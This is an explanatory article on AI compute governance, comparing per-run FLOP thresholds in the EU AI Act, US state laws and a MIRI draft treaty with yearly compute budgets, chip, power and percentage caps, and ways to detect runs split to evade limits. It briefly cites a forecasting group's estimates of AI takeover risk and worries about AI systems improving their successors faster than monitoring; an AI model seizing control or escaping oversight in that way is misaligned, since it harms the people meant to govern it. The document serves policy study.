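# Compute budgets for whole AI developers and states as an alternative to limits on single training runs

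## Limits on single training runs and limits on totals

A compute budget is a ceiling on the total computing power, or "compute", that one AI developer or state may use to develop AI models over a set period, such as a year. Most rules that govern AI through compute instead set a threshold for a single model or training run. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, recent statutes in California, New York and Illinois, and a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Both kinds of limit are based on counts of the same operations, but a developer can stay within one while exceeding the other.

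The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training takes so many operations that people write the totals in powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. The two are easy to mix up. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the threshold in one California bill as 10^26 "floating point operations per second", but the bill counted total operations, regardless of how long they took.

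A developer spends compute at several stages. In pretraining, it runs a very large amount of text or other data through a model and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model predicts the data well. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a task, or by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each such job is a training run. Many runs don't end in a product, including small experiments and runs that crash or give disappointing results. Developers also spend compute using existing models to write training data for new ones. Inference is the use of a finished model to respond to prompts. One response takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model responds to hundreds of millions of users, and the total can exceed the compute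 used to train it.

There is no agreed standard for what counts as "training compute". According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training. That was tolerable when pretraining made up nearly all of the total, a share Ball and Ramakrishnan put at roughly 99 percent. They report that by mid-2025 industry observers thought post-training took 10 to 20 percent and expected the figure to rise. The omission may be acceptable in a rule about one model, but a rule about a year's total has to include experiments and failed runs because they are part of that total.

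Regulators use training compute as a measure because it roughly tracks capability. As developers add compute, along with data and model size, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, though its usefulness at real tasks changes less predictably. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's team says it would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly. But nobody can test a capability until the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it. The measure's weakness is that methods improve, so a fixed number of FLOP corresponds to a more capable model each year. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and believes the recent trend is faster.

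### Per-run thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, which puts it in the class "with systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that providers can contest this presumption. The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. Providers of models in the class must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

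"Cumulative" compute here means the total across all stages of work on one model, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, not the total across a provider's models. A provider that trains ten separate models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold, but the presumption applies to none of them.

The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations, roughly five times what OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it into federal policy in October 2023 as a trigger for reporting requirements, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature used 10^26 in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and again in SB 53, which he signed in September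 2025 and which is now in force. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and also counts later training, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the definitions and thresholds that the laws share.

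In all of these laws, crossing the compute threshold triggers duties, and a developer that performs them may go on to train a model ten or a hundred times larger. A ceiling would forbid any run above it. MIRI's draft treaty contains both triggers and ceilings. Its *Article IV* would have each state ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the state would have to report the run to an international agency before it starts, hand over the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days or give notice that it needed longer. The agency could also order a pause during the run if monitoring turned up worrying behaviour. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval, and the treaty's executive council could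 create exceptions for particular uses by a two-thirds vote.

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is well below what companies already use. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, and the team estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The team set the ceiling so low because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce a dangerous system, which it compares to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little for anyone to build superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has no legal standing, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

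Article IV limits the size of training runs but not their number. With approval, a state could conduct a thousand runs of just under 10^24 FLOP in a year and still comply. The agency might well object to the thousandth application, but none of the article's numerical limits would require it to.

### The company as a trigger

The American state laws apply tests to the company as well as the model. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute test comes first, so a rich company whose models all stay under 10^26 has no duties under the law, however much compute it uses across all of them.

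New York came closer to counting total compute. Its original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on at least one frontier model. The amended act replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change probably makes it easier to establish which developers are covered, since companies already account for revenue. But coverage no longer depends on compute, so a young laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could train frontier models without meeting the revenue threshold.

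None of these laws caps how much compute a developer may use. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's amended act is similar, with sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure in the official text from the New York State Senate. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster covers in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

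Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for regulating the company first. Part of their argument is that training compute fails as a proxy for a model's capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Both models improved when they had more time to think, which uses inference compute that isn't counted in training totals.

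A second strand is about definitions. Legislators would have to decide whether the compute that generates synthetic data counts toward the model trained on it, whether to count the repeated stretch twice when a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that goes on learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could settle such questions, but doubt that the answers would remain suitable for long or that fifty states would give the same ones. They expect companies to exploit differences between definitions to keep models just under the limit.

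Their last point seems the strongest, that some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. It doesn't depend on how anyone counts. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. They compare AI firms with banks, where a lapse in procedure can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose product doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Many of the duties in banking law therefore apply to the institution, while those in drug law apply to the drug.

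Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover any entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose to count only spending on compute. Like a compute budget, the clause applies to a company's total across all its projects over twelve months. But it counts dollars rather than compute, and exceeding the threshold triggers duties rather than breaking a limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those duties would be.

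Their case only partly supports a compute budget. It gives good reasons to assign the budget to the company, but they chose a spending trigger largely to avoid counting FLOP, which a budget requires. Some of the counting problems they raise are easier to solve with a total. A budget that covers failed runs needn't decide which model a restarted run belongs to, because it counts each operation once, when it happens. But a model that keeps learning after release is harder to handle under a budget than under a trigger, because the compute of whole data centres may count as either training or inference.

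### The sum and the largest run

Suppose a developer carries out n runs in an accounting period, the span over which the rules add up use. Call the compute that the rules count for the first run c₁, for the second c₂, and so on. "Run" here covers any job that the rules charge, experiments included. A per-run ceiling T requires that

cᵢ ≤ T for every run i,

while a compute budget B requires that

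c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

The first condition depends only on the largest run and the second only on the total. Neither implies the other unless the rules also fix the number of runs. A developer can satisfy the first with any total by splitting its work into enough small runs, and can satisfy the second while using all of B on one run. For a state, the sum covers every developer in its jurisdiction, and B becomes a national ceiling that the state divides among them. The operations on the left-hand side are the charged compute. A few proposals cap totals of this kind, though some count chips, electrical power or a share of a company's computing instead of FLOP.

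An invented developer gives a sense of scale. It owns one million H100-equivalents, the H100 being an Nvidia chip for AI work that can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. (MIRI's remark that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP works out at the same rate.) Assume that over the year the fleet delivers 40 percent of its peak, its utilisation, with the rest lost to idle time, faults and waiting for data. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the fleet computes

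10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP.

If the rules count 30 percent of this compute against the budget, and the rest is mostly inference for customers, the counted compute is about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP a year. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the 30 percent in particular would depend on how the rules were drafted.

Working together, the million chips would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes, the European threshold in seven hours and the American one in just under three days. The year's charged compute would be enough for 38 runs of 10^26 FLOP. US state law would allow all 38, but would require the developer to publish and report on the resulting models. A budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would make the developer cut its charged compute by nearly half, but it could still use the whole budget on a single run twenty times the size of the American threshold.

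## What is capped: operations, chips, power or a share

The example above gave one company a fixed budget of FLOP per year. The proposals in this section instead limit the speed of hardware, the number of chips in a country, the electricity that data centres draw, or the percentage of a company's compute that may go towards better models. None sets a fixed yearly number of FLOP for training and research. Any of these limits can stand in for a FLOP budget on the day it takes effect, but the amounts of compute they allow diverge as developers buy more chips and chips improve.

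### Operations over a period

To apply an absolute budget, a regulator has to know how many operations each job that counts toward the budget used, which it can estimate in the same way as the example fleet's yearly total. The developer can still choose the size, number and timing of its runs. If the example developer used its whole fleet for training, it would use up a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in about two months. A developer with ten times as many chips could do so in under six days. A yearly budget therefore limits the total amount of training but doesn't stop a developer with many chips from producing a new model very quickly.

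One proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), does cap operations, but its aims are to lower emissions and to let academics and smaller companies earn money from being efficient. As in pollution trading schemes, the state would issue a limited number of permits that companies could buy and sell. The scheme would reduce the computation used for inference. People who worry about dangerous capabilities usually want instead to limit the compute used to develop the next model and leave customers' use of existing models alone.

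Anthony Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025) limits the compute used for each model, though it resembles a budget because it counts that compute unusually broadly. He would prohibit any model whose training took more than 10^27 FLOP until an international agreement lifted the cap. The count includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. The count stops only where a person has made a significant change to the material. But if a company trains several models and its staff discard most of them, the discarded ones don't count towards the one it keeps. The example developer, with 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP of charged compute a year, could comply by training four separate models, each just under the limit.

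Aguirre's prohibition applies to models, but his scheme would still collect most of the figures that a budget needs. Developers would register any training run above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency. Whoever holds the hardware would also report the total computation performed on it to that agency, and later to an international body as well, so regulators would have a total for every large fleet.

### Chips and their speed

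Aguirre pairs the training limit with a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for any system, which is the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A limit on training alone would let someone run a permitted model extremely fast, or run many copies that work together. Aguirre measures speed by dividing the compute that goes into the next output by the time since the last one. Every model that contributes to an output counts, so a group of AI agents that pass work to one another would be a single system, but copies that serve different customers separately would not. The example fleet delivers about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so its owner could run four unconnected systems at the limit.

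The same kind of number would do something quite different if it applied to everything a developer owned. A ceiling of R FLOP per second on a whole fleet implies a yearly maximum of

R × utilisation × 3.15 × 10^7 FLOP,

which for R = 10^20 and 40 percent utilisation is about 1.26 × 10^27. Inspectors would only need to know which chips the company had, and could ignore what it did with them. That is also the drawback. A company that served millions of customers would hit the ceiling at the same point as a company that did nothing but train, and either could turn its entire fleet over to training. A limit on hardware does at least prevent the rush that a yearly budget permits, because a developer can't save up unused chip time in January and spend it in June.

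The United States came close to capping hardware by country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that limited AI chip imports for most countries. The rule exempted the United States and 18 close allies, and it almost entirely barred exports to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Each remaining country could import 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, so a chip doesn't score higher merely by doing more operations at lower precision. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count against the country's allowance.

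A large cloud company from the United States or an allied country could apply for a status that exempted it from the rule's country allowances. In exchange, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 7 percent is 70,000 chips, which is more than the allowance of the country that hosts them. If the company doubled its fleet, its limit would rise to 140,000 chips, while the country's allowance would stay the same. The rule thus contained both an absolute cap and a percentage cap, but it limited only where chips went, so a US company could train as much as it liked at home. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

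A chip cap plays a much larger part in *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls the scenario Plan A and recommends it for the next fourteen years. The United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. The group estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Countries then cap their production of robots and compute, and companies need permits under the cap. Consumer hardware is exempt, although Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the plan might extend permits to it if production seemed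 on course to double.

Accounts differ on how fast the cap rises. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a passage in which countries hold robot and compute production to "'only' 4x annual growth". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe nations "capping growth at one doubling per year" through trade in compute permits. Over three years, the first rate gives a 64-fold increase and the second an eightfold one. The accounts may be compatible if the doubling refers to the economy, which Rodriguez and Cox also describe as roughly doubling every year.

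The cap is generous on either account. The passage in the review gives the United States a limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, which is 5,000 times the example fleet. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^31 FLOP in a year. A limit of that size wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Plan A relies on other rules to prevent that, mainly a ceiling on AI capabilities that the two governments raise together and a requirement that companies publish their AI research. The cap on robots and chips seems meant mostly to keep AI-driven industry from growing too fast for governments to manage.

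One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version of the plan that relies more on the chip cap. Governments would severely restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue, and the commenter guessed that in many cases this restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years. A national ceiling on chips would then come much closer to a compute budget, because a state with few chips can't do much training, whatever share of them it uses.

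### Electrical power

A limit on electricity would be even easier to check. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (Continuations, 2026), the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. He doesn't suggest a number. He expects the next stage of the race to be AI systems that improve their own successors, and thinks this depends so heavily on new capacity that even a coarse limit would delay it significantly.

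Wenger takes his system of checks from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States would declare their large data centres, as they now declare nuclear sites. A site that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide because satellites can see it and detect its heat. Inspectors would visit, sometimes at short notice, and an accounting system would track processors and memory through the supply chain. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more than the two leaders to serve their own populations.

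A power limit leaves operators free to decide how they use the electricity. An operator could increase its compute by installing newer chips that do more operations with the same power. It could also move chips from serving customers to training and research. In the example, where training and research use 30 percent of the fleet, moving all the chips would more than triple the compute for that work. Because Wenger's limit applies to additional data centres, a country that had built a great deal before the agreement would keep its advantage. A power limit is probably best seen as a way to slow the growth of total compute. It would slow training only to the extent that companies kept dividing their chips between customers and research as they do now.

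### A share of the developer's compute

The most detailed plan for limiting the research side of a company is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Under this plan, the government would set allocation floors, which are minimum shares of a company's compute for particular uses. At least 70 percent would go to inference for outside customers, and at least 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes, code included, with limited exceptions. The company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to non-profit safety groups. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities work, which includes training, experiments and the company's own use of AI to do research.

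The group presents these numbers as examples. It would start the safety floor at around 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement had been shown to work. It also thinks an inference floor could slow companies enough without a safety floor. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo has also mentioned a looser split, with 80 percent of compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. They list it under "compute budget limits", though it does not fix an amount of compute.

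The strictest option is a floor of 100 percent external inference. The AI Futures Project suggests it as a stopgap because it amounts to a pause on training that a government could impose with little preparation. Chips with no customer to serve would have to stand idle. Companies might avoid some of the effect by generating training data early and storing it, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, but they couldn't train a new frontier model. Under any of the floors, a company could try to disguise research as serving customers, for example by having an outside firm use its models to write training data and sell the results back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of their customers' use.

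The example fleet can perform about 1.26 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, so 5 percent is

0.05 × 1.26 × 10^28 ≈ 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

For a company that had been spending 30 percent of its compute on training and research, this is a cut of five sixths, to 5 percent. The remaining compute is still enough for six runs at the American threshold of 10^26 operations, or for one run six times that size. When the AI Futures Project modelled its floors, it assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. That assumption brings the effective figure closer to 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

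The allowance also grows with the fleet. If the developer doubles its number of chips, 5 percent becomes 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. At six times the original fleet, it reaches 3.8 × 10^27, the amount the developer was using before the rule. A developer that doubled its fleet every year would reach that point in just over two and a half years. An absolute budget would stay the same as the fleet grew, so the developer would have no reason to buy chips to get a larger research allowance.

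As chips improve, the limits start to allow different amounts of compute, even if the number of data centres never changes. The table shows the most compute the example developer could devote to training and research in a year under each limit, before and after it replaces its chips with ones that perform twice as many operations with the same electricity.

| Limit on the developer | Present chips | New chips |
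|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| One million H100-equivalents | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| The electricity that the fleet draws today | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| 5 percent of the developer's compute | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The limit in H100-equivalents holds only because it weights chips by speed. If the new chips are at least twice as fast, the developer can install at most half as many. A limit on the number of chips would let its compute double or more.

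A uniform percentage also favors the leading companies, because it keeps each company's research in proportion to its hardware. A uniform absolute budget holds the leaders back and lets others catch up. For example, a rival with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the example fleet, can perform only 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a budget of 2 × 10^27 FLOP for every developer wouldn't constrain it. A 5 percent cap would allow it 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for even one run at the American threshold.

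The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as another option in its survey of possible designs, and doesn't argue at length for percentages over them. One reason to prefer a percentage is presumably that the same figure can apply to companies of every size, so nobody has to decide how many FLOP each one gets. The group does say that compute rules in general apply equally to all frontier companies, which makes it hard for a government to use them against a company it dislikes. Individual budgets would lose some of that protection, since an official would have to set each one.

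A percentage is also easier to calculate if all of a company's chips are alike, because auditors can add up chip-hours without estimating FLOP. If the chips differ, the company could keep its fastest ones for research and serve customers with the old ones, so auditors would have to weight the hours by speed. In either case, they would have to know what each job was for, which a limit on chips or power doesn't require.

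The rule would need to state whether the percentages apply to the compute a company uses or the compute it owns. If they apply to compute used, then with the floors at 70 and 25 percent, a company may use one FLOP for capabilities work for every 14 it sells to customers. If customers wanted only half of the fleet's capacity, the allowance for capabilities work would fall from 5 percent of capacity to about 3.6 percent, and more than a quarter of the chips would have to stand idle. If the percentages apply to compute owned, the company in this example could not meet the 70 percent floor until it found more customers, perhaps by cutting its prices.

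When an inference floor lapses, the chips that served customers under it remain, and a company could immediately multiply its capabilities compute by up to twenty. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports a similar worry about Plan A from Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" for a much faster surge in AI capabilities if the deal collapses. The AI Futures Project accepts that an international agreement carries this danger. In Plan A, it proposes that the United States and China should each be able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails, so that neither gains from the chips built in the meantime. A low enough ceiling on chips avoids the problem because the extra chips are never built, but an absolute FLOP budget avoids it only if it also discourages companies from building more capacity than they can use.

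### Measuring the model or the risk

All of these limits weaken as training methods improve. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers may well publish an algorithm so efficient that it makes a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres irrelevant. Another commenter thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find such a method, because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. In a further reply, someone pointed out that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress directly. That concedes part of the objection, since it means a cap on compute needs other rules to support it.

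Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers limit something closer to capability. His post of 22 November 2026, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* covers, calls for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If a model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

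exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit would set a minimum score for every developer's models.

OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that developers commit to staying within a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He considers this urgent because AI may start to produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and these may outpace improvements in monitoring and safety. He named no initial limit or start date.

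Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP because a perplexity limit still works if a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same quality of prediction with a tenth of the compute. It also has disadvantages that FLOP lacks. Before a run, a developer can only forecast perplexity from earlier, smaller runs. The score also depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so companies would need a common test and would have to keep it out of their training data. More seriously, a model can become much more useful without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so a perplexity limit could miss much of the kind of gain that o1 made. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover such gains, but they are the least detailed part of the proposal.

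Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standards*, he connected it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pact that six technology companies signed in September 2026. He thinks discussing perplexity could help the companies develop the safety standards they agreed to in the pact. His support doesn't commit OpenAI's competitors, and a common limit is worth little until they accept it. They would also have to accept a measure that OpenAI had chosen.

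The AI Futures Project also doubts that compute is the best thing to limit, even though its floors are the most specific compute proposal of the group. One alternative is to restrict which models a company may use to automate its research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its preferred system would limit risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a set maximum.

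The group's illustrative maximum risk is about 1 percent per month for each company. The group assumes a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed, and supposes that regulation could reduce this to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. The group admits this is an enormous risk to permit, and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

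Its main objection to compute floors is their timing. A constant percentage adds most of its delay while AI systems are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AIs could help with safety research. A compute limit also doesn't reward a company for caution. Suppose a developer could choose a safer kind of model that needed ten times as much compute. Under a floor or a budget, the developer would use up its allowance ten times as fast by choosing that model, while under a risk limit it would gain room to proceed.

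These are good objections, but they assume that somebody can measure the risk. No assessor has a record of correct predictions about AI takeover, and two honest assessors could differ by a factor of ten with neither able to show the other wrong. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors for favourable numbers, and that a hostile government could use a subjective judgement as cover more easily than it could explain away a breach of a compute limit. It therefore recommends that governments begin with the simple pause, move on to either the floors or the restriction on models used for research, and adopt risk limits only when competent assessors exist.

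## How a budget resists splitting, and where it does not

Splitting means dividing a training effort among runs, sites, suppliers or companies so that each part stays under a limit. It works well against a per-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since the example developer can use nearly all its charged compute on 38 runs just below that threshold. Splitting gains the developer nothing under a budget, because the 38 runs add up to the same total as one large run.

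Splitting can leave a developer worse off under a budget. Suppose that dividing a job adds 20 percent to the total operations through waste. Under a per-run threshold, the developer spends more on electricity and chip time, but this expense may be small compared with the duties it avoids. Under a budget, the wasted operations also count against the allowance, so 2 × 10^27 FLOP of split training achieves only as much as about 1.67 × 10^27 FLOP in a single run.

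### One enormous run

A budget still lets a developer put all its compute into one run. A ceiling of 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year permits a run five times the European threshold. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it, so five models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 5 × 10^25. A tight budget might even encourage developers to concentrate their compute, because a company that has to make cuts may well drop its small exploratory projects and put what is left into its next flagship model.

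A regulator can deal with this by imposing both limits. If no run may exceed T and the year's total may not exceed B, then n runs of full size use n × T, so

n ≤ B / T.

With a run limit T of 10^26 FLOP and a budget B of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the example developer could do at most 20 full-size runs, or 12 if experiments and failed runs used 40 percent of its budget. It could do more runs if they were smaller. A budget would also close the gap in MIRI's draft treaty, whose numerical limits would allow a state to do a thousand runs of just under 10^24 FLOP. A national ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow about ten. The run limit has no effect if T is larger than B, and the budget has no effect if B is more than the hardware can deliver.

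Combining the budget B with a per-run limit T brings back some of the splitting problem, because a developer could try to evade T by training one model in several pieces and presenting each piece as a separate run. Under the budget, the model could receive at most B/T times the compute allowed for a single run within one accounting period, which is 20 times in this example, although a run that straddles two periods could draw on both budgets. Without a budget, a developer that used its whole fleet for a year could reach 126 times. A lower B/T ratio reduces the gain from evasion but also leaves less compute for ordinary research. At a ratio of two, a developer that trained one full-size model would have only T left that year for all its experiments, failed runs and smaller models.

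### Many sites and suppliers

Developers have lawful reasons to spread a run over several places, mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who thought that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. So dispersal by itself isn't a sign of evasion. Whether split training yields an equally capable model is a separate question.

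Researchers call splitting a run to avoid a rule compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into small ones that the bank needn't report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) discussed the problem while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and proposed that companies supplying computing power keep records on their largest customers and help the government check them. A supplier can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it has the records for all of them. When a run is spread over several suppliers, nobody has all the records, and pooling them raises problems with commercial secrets and antitrust law.

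Heim and colleagues saw some reason to think that developers would struggle to evade a compute threshold by splitting training among suppliers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is slightly above present models, a developer would have to spread its next model over more than ten suppliers to stay below it at each one. Few companies can supply compute on that scale, and using them all unnoticed would be even harder than finding them.

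A year later, Kryś and colleagues were less confident. Newer training methods need far less communication between sites, and they think this makes splitting across suppliers significantly more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They expect splitting to be hard to detect unless suppliers share information, and think work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads is moving too slowly. Some proposals would restrict fast networking equipment instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such measures, relays a warning that the usefulness of these restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now be done with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips.

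Kryś and colleagues add, however, that the new methods change how developers can use compute but don't reduce how much they need. This favours limits on total compute, because dispersing training weakens rules that rely on it taking place in one big cluster but leaves the number of operations roughly the same or higher.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sets out the most detailed detection scheme. Suppliers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using coded identifiers to protect privacy. The scheme sorts jobs into training, possible training and everything else. It errs towards treating jobs as suspect, because a needless inspection does less harm than a missed run. It adds up each customer's suspect jobs over time and across suppliers, and flags the customer for inspection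 if the total is too high.

The scheme assumes, among other things, that fewer than ten suppliers can host frontier training and that a developer will want to finish a model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if evasion were possible but took three years or more, because by then the evader's model would be out of date. They argue from scenarios and haven't tested the scheme on records from real frontier training.

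To enforce either a budget or a per-run threshold, the regulator would have to add up almost the same compute for each customer. A per-run threshold also requires it to show that jobs running in parallel were parts of a single run. Seferis and Fist would infer this from the data that passes between the jobs, but they admit that the inference could fail if the parts of a run could ever train almost independently. Under a budget, that failure wouldn't matter on hardware whose records the regulator has, because each job counts towards the total whether or not it belongs with the others. Rented chips count too, provided that the rules attribute their use to the customer.

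The regulator would still have to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the defence against splitting fails if customers can disguise training and the supplier can't recognise it. A budget that exempts inference would fail in the same way. Rahman and Tajdari propose software that classifies jobs by signals such as memory use and power consumption. Training leaves a physical trace because it includes a backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass that produces an answer.

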